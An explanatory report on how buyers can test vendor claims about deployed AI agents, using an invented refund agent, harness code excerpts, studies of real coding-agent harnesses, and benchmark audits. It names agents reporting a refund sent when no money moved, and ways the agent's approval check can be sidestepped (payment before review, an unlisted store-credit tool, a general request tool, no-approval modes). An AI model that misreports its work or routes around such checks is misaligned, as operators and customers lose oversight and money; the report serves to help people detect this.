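# How practitioners assess capability and oversight claims for deployed AI agents

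## What a deployed agent consists of and what is claimed for it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action, until the task ends. A language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that takes in text and produces text. Companies use agents for work that staff used to do, such as answering customers, updating sales records, or writing and testing code. Many of these companies buy their agents and have to judge whether an agent can do what the seller says, whether the people who are said to supervise it really do, and whether it is worth the money.

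### A model and a harness

On its own, a language model answers one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can output a request to look up an order but cannot do the lookup itself. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), the model expresses the intent to use a tool, and other software executes it. That software is the harness, which is everything in an agent except the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

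"Harness" is a new term. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) note that it has no settled definition. They divide the harness into eight components, while Barbaste and colleagues count seven. The older term is "scaffold". An "evaluation harness", by contrast, is software that runs a finished agent through a set of test tasks.

A tool is an action that the harness makes available to the model, such as a database search, a payment or an email. The control loop is the part of the harness that calls the model, executes the action the model chose, returns the result and determines when to stop. One pass through the loop is a step. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats the loop as essential because a system without one produces a single answer and stops, making it a text generator rather than an agent. The trace is the recorded sequence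 of model outputs, actions, results and human decisions in one run.

An invented example will serve from here on. An online shop runs a refund agent, which reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, and either pays or passes the case to a person. (The shop, the agent and all their figures are made up.) A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. The run goes as follows:

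1. The control loop sends the model her message, the shop's instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The harness runs the search and returns the record: one kettle, $64, delivered 12 days ago.
2. The model requests the refund policy, and the harness returns it. The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days.
3. The model outputs a request to pay $64. The harness holds the request until an employee approves it, then sends the payment order and returns a confirmation.
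4. The model writes a reply to the customer, and the loop stops.

Had the kettle arrived 45 days ago, the model could have chosen the tool that hands the case to a member of staff.

The trace of this run ends with a sentence such as "your refund is on its way", which doesn't establish that the money has moved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent, which may say at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked, although the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Many of the claims below are based on the transcript.

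### Who can see what

Five parties have a part in the refund of the kettle, and no one of them sees the whole of it.

| Party | Its part | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Runs the language model and rents it out | The text that enters and leaves the model; not the shop's payments |
| Vendor | Supplies the harness and sells the agent | Its own harness and, if it hosts the agent, the traces; not the inside of a rented model |
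| Operator | The shop, which runs the agent on its own work and answers for the results | Its own orders, payments and complaints; of the agent, whatever the vendor exposes |
| Reviewer | The employee who approves payments | What the approval screen shows |
| Affected customer | The woman with the kettle | The messages she receives and the money that arrives |

One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they sell agents that run on their own models. Usually, though, the roles are split between companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that almost all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

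The index by Staufer and colleagues also suggests how little an operator may be able to see. Of the 30 products, 23 were fully closed, so outsiders could inspect neither the harness nor the model. Ten provided detailed traces of the agent's actions, and six provided only a summary of its reasoning. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. The researchers worked from public documents and did not test the products, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so paying customers may well see more than these counts suggest. Prospective buyers, however, have much the same information as the researchers.

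According to the index, when a business configures an agent on a vendor's platform, the vendor cannot foresee every setting in which the agent will be used, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The business's own customers know less about the agent than either. For 21 of the 30 agents, the index found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI system, and business platforms generally leave that duty to the business using the agent.

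Some vendors have begun to disclose some of the data behind their figures. Zendesk (2026), a large seller of customer-service software, added a table in May that lists which tickets it counted as automated resolutions. Such a list is much more useful than the percentage alone to an operator that wants to check the figure.

### Capability, oversight and value

Suppose the vendor of the refund agent tells the shop that the agent "resolves 80% of cases", that "a human approves every payment" and that it "pays for itself in six months". The first claim is about capability, the second about oversight and the third about value, so each needs different evidence. All three omit the details needed to judge whether they are true.

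Figures like the 80% are common in this market. Fin, which sells a customer-service agent of the same name, reports on its *Resolution Rate* page an average of 76% across all customers and above 80% for the best installations. OpenAI (2025) wrote that Zendesk's agents, which ran on its models and were still in a pilot, were raising automation rates "toward 80%". Both companies earn money from the products they describe.

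Such a figure depends on which cases it covers. Fin's own *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* warns that resolving 85% of password resets is a different achievement from resolving 65% of all incoming queries, including refunds. The shop's vendor could reach 80% by counting questions about opening hours, or by leaving out every case that the agent passed to a person in its first step.

"Resolved" is even harder to interpret, because vendors define it differently. Salesforce's *AI Customer Service Automation in Australia* defines the resolution rate as the share of inquiries that AI handles from first touch to completion without human intervention. Fin counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or stays silent for 24 hours after the last answer. A frustrated customer who leaves therefore counts as an "assumed resolution", unless the software detects the frustration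 and escalates. Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has a language model assess whether the conversation settled the request. It counts conversations that pass as "verified" resolutions and labels the rest "contained", meaning that the agent handled them and the customer did not come back.

On 18 May 2026 Zendesk changed what it does with the contained ones. As Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) sets out, the automated resolution rate used to be

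verified ÷ (unassisted + assisted escalations + contained + verified)

and it became

(contained + verified) ÷ (unassisted + assisted escalations + contained + verified).

"Unassisted" conversations contain only small talk or system replies. In an "assisted escalation", the agent helps before a person finishes the job. In an invented set of 1,000 conversations, 100 are unassisted, 250 are assisted escalations, 200 are contained and 450 are verified. The old formula counts only the verified resolutions and gives 45%, while the new one adds the contained ones and gives 65%, with the same agent and the same customers. Zendesk told customers to expect a rise, kept the two kinds of resolution separate on the dashboard, and still bills only for the verified ones. An operator that compares a slide from April with one from June will still see an apparent improvement that comes only from the change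 in formula.

The oversight claim is that a human approves every payment. This would be true whether the reviewer's screen showed the order record, the policy and the customer's photograph of the kettle, or only "$64: approve?" and a button. The claim also gives no information about how many requests the reviewer handles in an hour, how many she refuses, or what the agent does after a refusal.

The word "every" in an approval claim also needs checking. Staufer and colleagues report that actions in HubSpot's agent builder require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. A statement about the default setting can therefore be accurate even if the installed agent makes payments without supervision. Gertler and colleagues point out that written instructions guide a model but do not enforce anything, so a mandatory check has to be in software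 outside the model's discretion. If the shop's approval rule is only a sentence in the instructions, the model can output a payment request that nobody approved, and the harness will carry it out.

A value claim depends on the other two claims, so it has their gaps as well as its own. Suppose the shop has 10,000 refund cases a month, staff time costs $4 a case, the vendor charges $1 for each case it counts as resolved, and installation costs $144,000 (all figures invented). If staff no longer have to handle 80% of the cases, the shop saves $32,000 a month, pays $8,000 in fees and recovers its outlay in six months, as promised. But if a quarter of those 8,000 customers later telephone the shop and staff handle their cases after all, the fees stay the same, the saving drops to $24,000 a month, and payback takes nine months. Adding $4,000 a month for the reviewer's time extends payback to twelve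 months.

Whether the vendor refunds its fee for the customers who telephone depends on the contract. Fin charges $0.99 per outcome and deducts the charge when a customer returns to the same conversation, but the rule has no explicit provision for customers who phone instead. Fin also charges for a handoff to a person if the operator has configured the procedure to end that way. That may be fair, since the agent has done part of the work, but the operator should not count the case as one handled without staff.

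### Why ordinary software buying copes badly

Companies usually buy software by requesting proposals, comparing features and watching a demonstration. TechTarget's *AI agents in enterprise software* argues that this procedure suits programs with predefined workflows and clear boundaries, but falls short for systems that choose their own actions across several other systems. An accounting program that adds up an invoice correctly in a demonstration will do so again, but an agent that handles a refund request correctly may fail on the same request the next day.

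Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³). In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the consistency of 15 models by running each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The average score across tasks was low for all the models.

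The consistency score can distinguish between agents with the same success rate. Suppose two refund agents both succeed in 80% of runs. One handles every domestic order correctly and fails on every foreign one, so its consistency is 1. The other has a one-in-five chance of failing on any order, so its consistency over many runs is 0.36. The shop can use the first agent by sending foreign orders to staff. It has no similar fix for the second, because it cannot tell beforehand which orders need a person.

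Rabanser and colleagues used two test sets, one of which simulates customer service. In that set, every model's most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, broke the rules markedly less often than older ones. The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks and one harness, and a language model judged them. They give the shop a reason to test whether its own agent gets amounts right, but they don't provide an estimate of how often it will get them wrong.

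The product can also change after the purchase. OpenAI reports that Zendesk can evaluate, test and deploy a new model in under 24 hours, and Salesforce's *Agent Harness* advertises the freedom to swap models while keeping tools, data connections and policies in place. This is good engineering for the vendor, and the new model is often better, but an operator who ran a trial in March tested a pairing of model and harness that may no longer exist in June. Gertler and colleagues note that the harness can also change between releases, between runs, and within a single run where agents edit their own tools and settings.

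Some errors surface late. The French retailer Fnac tested models from OpenAI and Google for customer support and found that the agents kept mixing up serial numbers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic become AI consultants*, which relays a report by The Information. In live refund work, a mix-up of that kind can pay a customer $164 instead of $64, and the customer has little reason to complain. After 24 hours of silence, the case would meet Fin's definition of an assumed resolution. It could also pass Zendesk's verification, since the checking model reads only the text of the conversation, which may contain no mistakes. The shop would find the error when somebody reconciled the accounts.

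Buyers of AI agents now have published lists of questions to ask vendors. TechTarget's covers twelve areas, including permissions, human oversight, audit records, performance claims and pricing, and one of its questions is which transaction values require human approval. Salesforce suggests asking how a tool that looks good in a pilot copes with full production. Wonderchat, a small vendor, tells buyers to ask who audits the reported result, and to request the formula, the denominator and an export of individual conversations. Several of these lists come from sellers, and they are evidence of what people ask, not of whether asking helps buyers get better agents. Vendors can also evade some questions more easily than others. They can answer TechTarget's "What mechanisms prevent behavioral drift and hallucinatory outcomes?" by describing the product, whereas an export of conversations lets a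 buyer check each "resolved" case against its own payment records.

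## What inspecting the control loop shows

A buyer can check some of a vendor's claims without running the agent, by reading the code of its control loop. The loop of the refund agent might look like this (the code is invented, like the shop):

```
 1  needs_approval = {"pay_refund"}
 2  history = [shop_instructions, customer_message]
 3  repeat up to 20 times:
 4      context = newest_part_of(history, max_words = 50000)
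 5      output = call_model("model-x", context, tools)
 6      action = parse(output)
 7      if action.name in needs_approval and not employee_approves(action):
 8          result = "refused by staff"
 9      else:
10          result = execute(action, time_limit = 30 seconds)
11      history.add(output, result)
12      log(output, result)
13      if action.name in {"send_reply", "hand_to_staff"}:
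14          end the run
15  execute("hand_to_staff")
```

Lines 2 and 4 build the context, the text that the model receives. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the history on every pass, up to 50,000 words. Line 5 calls the model and gives it the list of tools. Line 6 parses the output, turning the model's text into a tool name and the details that tool needs, such as `pay_refund`, an order number and $64.

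Line 7 checks permission. If the tool is on the list in line 1, the harness waits for an employee, and if she refuses, the model receives "refused by staff" in place of a result. In all other cases, line 10 executes the action. Lines 11 and 12 record what happened in the history that the model receives on the next pass and in a log for the shop. Lines 13 and 14 end the run when the agent has answered the customer or handed the case to staff, which takes four passes in the cracked kettle case. If neither has happened after 20 passes, line 15 hands the case to staff.

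### What "a human approves" can mean

Moving the permission check below the execution takes a small edit to lines 7 to 10:

```
 7      result = execute(action, time_limit = 30 seconds)
 8      if action.name in needs_approval and not employee_approves(action):
 9          result = try_to_reverse(action)
```

An employee still gives a verdict on every payment, so the vendor can still make the same claim that a human approves every payment. But the $64 has left the shop's account before she sees the request. Her refusal no longer stops the payment and instead starts an attempt to get the money back, which can fail. Reviewing payments afterwards is a much weaker control, though it isn't necessarily a bad design, since customers get their money sooner and the shop may accept the risk for small sums.

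Even with the check in its original place, an approval covers only one action, not the outcome of the case. After a refusal, the model chooses again on the next pass and may hand the case to staff or request a payment of $50 instead. If the shop has given the agent a tool for issuing store credit, the agent can give the customer $64 in credit without approval, because line 1 lists only `pay_refund`.

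The function behind `employee_approves` is also worth reading, because the approver may be another language model. Barbaste and colleagues describe an optional gate in Hermes, an open-source harness, where a second model answers "approve", "deny" or "escalate". In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a reviewer model assesses actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, and the harness blocks an action if the reviewer times out or returns a malformed answer. Both designs may be sensible, but "a human approves" doesn't accurately describe either one.

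Settings can remove the check altogether. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has four approval modes. The strictest only lets the model read, and the loosest, YOLO, runs every action without a prompt. Harnesses also differ in what they do when nobody is available to approve an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refuses actions by background helper agents that would otherwise trigger a prompt. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot's background agents can go ahead without approval.

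### Questions the code can settle

For the refund agent, the 15 lines answer most of what the shop would want to know about control.

| Question | Lines | Answer for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step? | 5–6 | The model, on every pass |
| Which actions skip approval? | 1, 7 | All except `pay_refund` |
| What happens after an error or timeout? | 10–11 | The model receives the error and chooses again |
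| What drops out of the model's context? | 4 | The oldest text first |
| Which model runs? | 5 | "model-x", on every pass |
| What does the log keep? | 12 | The model's outputs and the results |
| Where can a person take over? | 7, 13–15 | At a payment, at a handoff and after 20 passes |

One of several problems for the shop is that the time limit in line 10 can make it pay twice. If the payment service takes 40 seconds, the harness stops waiting after 30 and reports a timeout, although the money is on its way. The model has received no confirmation, so it may request the payment again. The employee then sees a second, identical request for $64, and if she approves it, the shop pays $128 for a $64 kettle. Programmers usually prevent this by attaching a unique reference to each payment, which lets the payment service reject duplicates. A reader can check whether the code does this.

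Line 4 can remove the shop's instructions to the agent. They are the oldest entry in the history, so line 4 removes them first when a customer pastes in a long correspondence. The agent would continue without them, and the log would not record their removal. Exempting the instructions from the cut would fix this.

The log lacks information needed to assess the oversight claim. It includes refusals, because "refused by staff" is a result, but when an employee approves a payment, it includes only the payment. The shop couldn't find out later which employee approved it, what was on their screen, or how long they took. Anyone who wants to measure oversight needs to log these details from the first day.

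A list of tool names, as in line 1, protects the shop only if each tool does one thing. Coding agents often have a tool that can run any command, and its name doesn't show what a particular command will do. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the open-source harness OpenCode therefore analyses the grammar of each command, and Hermes undoes disguises such as split quotation marks before it compares the command with 47 dangerous patterns. If the refund agent had a general tool for sending requests to the shop's other systems, it might reach the payment service without using `pay_refund`. The reader has to check both the list and what every tool can do.

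### Two studies of real harnesses

Two studies from 2026 read the source code of real agents in this way. Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven harnesses, ten of them in the versions current in July. They also kept the April versions of eight harnesses from an earlier edition and compared the code across the quarter. They did not benchmark or rank anything. For each harness they described seven subsystems:

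- the loop itself
- the connection to the model
- the tools
- memory and context
- safety and permissions
- the coordination of several agents
- the means of extending the harness with add-ons

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) classifies thirteen open-source coding agents along twelve dimensions. Rombaut examined one fixed version of each and recorded a file and line number as evidence for the classifications, so others can check them. Rombaut worked alone and used language models to find and summarise code, then checked their output against the source code. The two samples share six systems and cover eighteen in total. None is a customer-service product, so the shop can use the method and the questions but not the counts.

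Rombaut suggests that the most fundamental difference between the systems is arguably who or what drives the loop. In nine of the thirteen, the model selects the tools and where to look. In Agentless and AutoCodeRover, ordinary code fixes the order of the phases and calls the model at set points. Aider's model has no tools to call. The user picks the files and starts each round, and the software runs tests on the model's edits and returns any errors to the model for another try. In Prometheus, the model chooses freely within a stage, but code controls the moves between stages.

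Eleven of the thirteen combine several kinds of loop, so these categories don't separate them cleanly. Moatless Tools, for example, can run the same inner agent in a simple loop or in a tree search, which explores and scores alternative sequences of actions, depending on a configuration setting. A buyer who asks whether a product "is an agent" may therefore get a different answer for each stage of the work and each configuration.

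The conditions that end a run also vary widely. Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex stop when the model stops requesting actions, and that neither automatically detects when an agent is repeating itself. Gemini CLI has a default limit of 100 turns and aborts after five identical tool calls. OpenCode asks the user what to do after three identical calls. If the model tries to finish after changing code, and there is no fresh evidence that the change works, Hermes sends it back to continue. A similar rule for the refund agent could withhold its final reply until the payment service confirmed the refund, which would prevent it from telling the customer that money was on its way when it wasn't.

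Seven of the eleven agents manage memory by having a model summarise the older history once the history passes a threshold. Gemini CLI does this at half of the model's limit and keeps the latest 30% of the history word for word. A reader can tell from the code when a summary will replace the original text, but not whether the summary will keep the date the kettle arrived, which the refund depends on. Hermes keeps the full transcript in storage when it summarises, so an investigator could at least find the date afterwards.

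Error handling can be equally specific. Pi, a deliberately small harness, does not execute any action from a model output that hit the length limit, because a request that was cut off can still look valid. For example, a request to refund $164 that was cut off after "16" would become a valid request to refund $16. A reviewer can find this rule in the code in a minute, whereas a demonstration would almost never trigger it.

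Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest harness in the study, covers all seven subsystems in a core of roughly 100 lines, if having no coordination between agents counts as covering that subsystem. The whole source tree has about 5,000 lines. The harness has one loop, one tool that runs commands, a message list that grows without limit, and caps on steps and cost. Its reported score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, is above 74%, compared with a reported 69.1% for Codex, which has about 1.1 million lines.

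Those two scores don't show that the small harness works as well as the large one. The developers reported their own scores, using different models at different times, so Barbaste and colleagues removed the scores from their comparison table. Measuring how much each part of a harness contributes requires controlled experiments. But Mini-SWE-Agent does show that a working control loop can be short enough for an engineer to read in one short sitting. Much of the code in the larger products serves other purposes that a buyer may well want, such as safety, the user interface and add-ons.

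Barbaste and colleagues also searched about four million lines of code for general-purpose agent frameworks (ready-made libraries for building agents), such as LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI. They found none in the code that runs the agents. All eleven development teams had written their own loops. Aider and OpenCode were borderline cases, because Aider can install one such library to search its own help pages and OpenCode uses an outside library to communicate with models. A buyer therefore can't rely on familiarity with a popular framework to understand how one of these products behaves, and somebody has to read the loop itself. The finding does not hold for every coding agent, since Prometheus, in Rombaut's sample, runs on LangGraph, one of the frameworks Barbaste and colleagues looked for.

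### Agent washing

The question of who chooses the next step also separates agents from products that only carry the name. The shop's vendor could have sold it this program instead:

```
order = find_order(model_extracts_order_number(message))
reason = model_classifies(message)
if reason is "damaged" and order.age <= 30 days and employee_approves(order.price):
    pay_refund(order); send_standard_reply()
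else:
    hand_to_staff(message)
```

This is a fixed workflow that calls a language model twice. Its trace for the cracked kettle would look much like the agent's, but a programmer has set the order of the steps, and the model can't change it. If a customer forgets to give her order number, the agent can try searching by email address or write back to ask, while the workflow sends her to staff.

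The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) calls it "agent washing" when vendors rebrand existing products, such as chatbots, AI assistants and scripted automation, "without substantial agentic capabilities". In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of agentic AI vendors were real. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most about 6.5% of the vendors were selling what they claimed.

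Gartner's estimate is hard to use because its announcement does not name the 130 vendors, state the criteria they met or explain how anyone counted them. The criteria matter because the systems in Rombaut's sample range from fixed pipelines to free choice, with many mixtures in between, so the number of "real" agents depends on where one draws the line. Agentless and Aider would fail a strict definition, although researchers routinely call both coding agents and their developers do not hide how they work. Gartner also sells advice to companies choosing among these vendors, so it benefits somewhat if the market looks risky. The figure of 130 is best read as an expert's impression that relabelling was common in mid-2025.

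Unlike Gartner, Staufer and colleagues published the criteria they used to define an agent for their index, so a buyer can apply them to a product. A system had to make at least three tool calls on its own, work from a general goal without step-by-step instructions, choose its own tools, and be able to change something outside the conversation. Their searches turned up 95 candidates, of which 30 entered the index. Products also had to be prominent, publicly available and useful for general purposes, so the 30 can't be compared with Gartner's estimate of how many agents are genuine.

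Gartner (2026) returned to the subject in May with a warning about supply chain planning software, which described in more detail what the products lacked but gave no new count of vendors. It said that most "agentic" features in that market interpreted questions, made recommendations and held conversations, but left how decisions are made largely unchanged. Many products could not reorder their objectives, negotiate trade-offs or adapt how they carried out a plan. Gartner warned that relabelled automation leads to poor investments and long-term dependence on one vendor. The announcement covers only one market and again gives no method, but buyers can test for the limits it describes, for example by changing a constraint halfway through a task and checking whether the product changes its plan.

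A vendor accused of agent washing can reasonably reply that a fixed workflow may be the better product. Gartner said in 2025 that many uses sold as agentic didn't require an agent. It recommended agents where decisions are needed, automation for routine workflows and assistants for simple retrieval, and in 2026 it repeated that traditional automation suits repetitive tasks of low complexity. Software engineering offers some support too. Agentless follows a fixed sequence that finds the faulty code, generates 20 candidate repairs by default and picks one by majority vote. Rombaut cites a 2025 paper by its developers as evidence that such a pipeline can match or beat freely acting agents on SWE-bench. That comparison used the models of its time, and today's models may make better use of the freedom to choose their own steps.

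For the shop, the choice depends on its mix of cases. In an invented example, 7,000 of its 10,000 monthly refund cases are simple ones with an order number and a plain reason, and an agent could also handle 1,000 of the odd ones. The workflow takes the same path through all 7,000, so the shop can test each branch once and then monitor only the two model calls, which can still misread a message. The agent may take a different path each time, so to gain the extra 1,000 cases the shop must either accept that variation in all 8,000 or pay for both systems and send only the odd cases to the agent. Many shops would sensibly choose the workflow. Relabelling a workflow as an agent harms the shop when it pays an agent's price for the workflow, or plans its staffing on the promise that the product will handle cases nobody foresaw.

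### What the code leaves open

Code sets limits on what an agent can do, but reading it reveals little about how often the agent will take any particular action within those limits. In the original refund loop, `pay_refund` never runs without a verdict from `employee_approves`, whatever the model outputs. A reader can confirm that from the 15 lines of code, but can't learn from them whether the model will request $64 or $164, whether it will treat a delivery 45 days ago as within the policy, or how it will respond to a customer who lies. Those depend on the model, so the shop has to test for them. Similarly, Rombaut made no claims about performance because published scores combine the effects of the harness and the model, and the model probably matters more.

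Parts of the product may also sit on servers that the reader can't inspect. Codex is open source, but Barbaste and colleagues report that it fetches its instructions for each model from OpenAI while it runs, so OpenAI can change how the agent behaves without releasing new code. Gemini CLI sends each request through a router that picks among several Gemini models. Mistral Vibe, the French company Mistral's coding agent, selects among variants of its instructions as in an A/B test, so two customers with identical software may get different agents. In the refund loop, "model-x" is only a name, and the provider could change which model it refers to.

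The evidence for Claude Code is weaker still. Rombaut left it out because Anthropic had not published its source code. Barbaste and colleagues worked from a copy of the source that had circulated since March 2026. The product had been updated by July, and they note that it may differ from what they read. Statements about its internals, including the one above about background helpers, therefore describe a version from the spring.

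Inspection findings go out of date quickly, even when the source is open. Between April and July, Mistral Vibe replaced its file-editing method with a stricter one, and Gemini CLI lost a tool that let the model save memories. In April, Barbaste and colleagues wrote that Codex, unlike Claude Code, did not use a language model to screen actions. By July, Codex had the reviewer model described earlier, so this difference was gone. An operator relying in summer on notes from the spring code would have missed that model's role in approvals.

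A vendor can also withdraw access to the source. Google announced in May that it would replace Gemini CLI, which it had developed in the open, with a successor that it ships without source code. In June it ended the old product's service for consumers, though business customers with certain licences kept access.

Careful readers also make mistakes. Barbaste and colleagues corrected two of their own. They had named the wrong language for Codex's permission rules, and they had said a Mistral tool made approximate edits when it only used approximate matches in its error messages. Neither mistake would have harmed a buyer much, but specialists made them while studying these systems full time. A company's engineer who has only an afternoon should ask a colleague to check any conclusion that money depends on.

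### When the source is closed

Most buyers of a refund agent will never see its control loop. They have to work out what it would show from documentation, traces and a run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where the agent's actions have no real effect.

Documentation can name the model, list the approval settings and explain how to stop the agent. The 2025 AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues, the latest edition, records how much of this vendors disclose. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Safety and evaluation information was missing much more often, for 135 of 240 entries. Business platforms, the group closest to the refund agent, had the highest share of missing safety entries, at 69 of 104.

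Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four, including HubSpot's and IBM's, could act on their own and had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once. For many business products, the researchers couldn't tell whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Nine agents had no documented guardrails against harmful actions. Seven of the 13 business platforms documented guardrails that customers could set up but no isolation of the agent from other systems.

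Vendors disclosed even less about testing. The index found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. The AI Agent Index website reports that only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. HubSpot named a firm that had tried to break into its system, but published neither the method nor the results. An empty entry means only that nothing was public, so the shop can use the index as a list of things to ask vendors for.

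Traces can replace a different part of the reading. If the steps come in the same order in the traces of 50 varied refund cases, the product is probably a fixed workflow. The timestamps show whether the employee's approval came before or after the payment. The traces would also show a repeated payment request after a timeout and, if they name the model, a change of model. But they contain only past events that the vendor chose to record, so they can't show how the agent behaves under a setting that nobody has used.

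A sandboxed run lets the shop create the situations that it would otherwise look for in the code. It needs invented orders, a fake payment service that keeps its own record, and an employee to play the reviewer. The shop can then try the following:

- Refuse a payment, and see whether the agent requests a smaller sum or offers store credit.
- Delay the payment service's confirmation by a few minutes, and count the payments.
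- Paste 60,000 words of old correspondence into the customer's message, and ask for a refund on day 45.
- Leave the approval request unanswered overnight.
- Start the agent from an automatic trigger instead of a customer's message, and compare the payments with the approvals.

These tests are worth running because the payment service keeps its own record, which doesn't depend on what the agent or its vendor reports. A single payment without an approval proves that there is a way around the check, but even two hundred payments with approvals don't rule one out, because it may lie in a setting or trigger that the shop didn't try. Someone with access to the code has to inspect it to rule that out.

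## How a published benchmark score is produced

Vendors quote benchmark scores far more readily than they show their code. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. The shop's vendor might write on a slide, "Our agent runs on GPT-6 Astra, which scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0." The slide is invented, but the score comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model.

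The 72.6% depends on more than the model. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark score as the output of a pipeline with five inputs: the model, the harness, the set of tasks, the budget of time and attempts, and the grading rule. Changing any one of them can move the score by more than the difference between rival models' scores.

### The model

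A model's own contribution to a score is easiest to see when everything else stays the same. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave a dozen models the same instructions, tools and 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online retailer of computer parts. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. Together with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it led the others by more than ten percentage points.

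The kind of failure also varied by model. When asked to find customers in the gold loyalty tier, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer ID. GPT-5 retrieved the right support tickets but didn't recognize a customer's request for a refund on a delivered package as a return. A refund agent could make either mistake, though the second is harder to spot in a demonstration. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the simulated retailer. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how today's models would perform.

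### The harness

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on puzzles, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through the same ARC-AGI-3 tasks in two harnesses. The tasks are small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the model's best score as 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts (summarises) long conversations so that the model can go on using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

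| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

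Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness with it set to "max", and it cost less.

OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), using its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. Line 4 of the refund agent's loop cuts the history in the same crude way. If the shop's vendor quoted Astra's 99.9%, it would be quoting a result that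 depends on features its own harness lacks.

OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but it fairly points out that ChatGPT and Codex use these settings. ARC Prize now reports both results because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness tests a model with the memory features its maker designed for it.

Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other can mislead. OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8%, with a footnote that Astra had run in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the two scores without that caveat. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain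 for one generation of models.

### The task set

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real bug reports mentioned earlier, gives an agent a report and the code as it stood before the repair. The agent writes a fix without seeing the tests, and it passes if the fixed code passes all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

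- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded one particular implementation. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had a mixture of faults.

OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, which is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, and those are more likely to have bad tests. The 16.4% figure excludes any faults in the 362 tasks outside the audit. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the share of flawed tasks lower, at 5% to 10%.

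The audit also found a problem that raises scores. The bug reports and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Because bad tests lower scores, readers have no simple way to correct for both problems.

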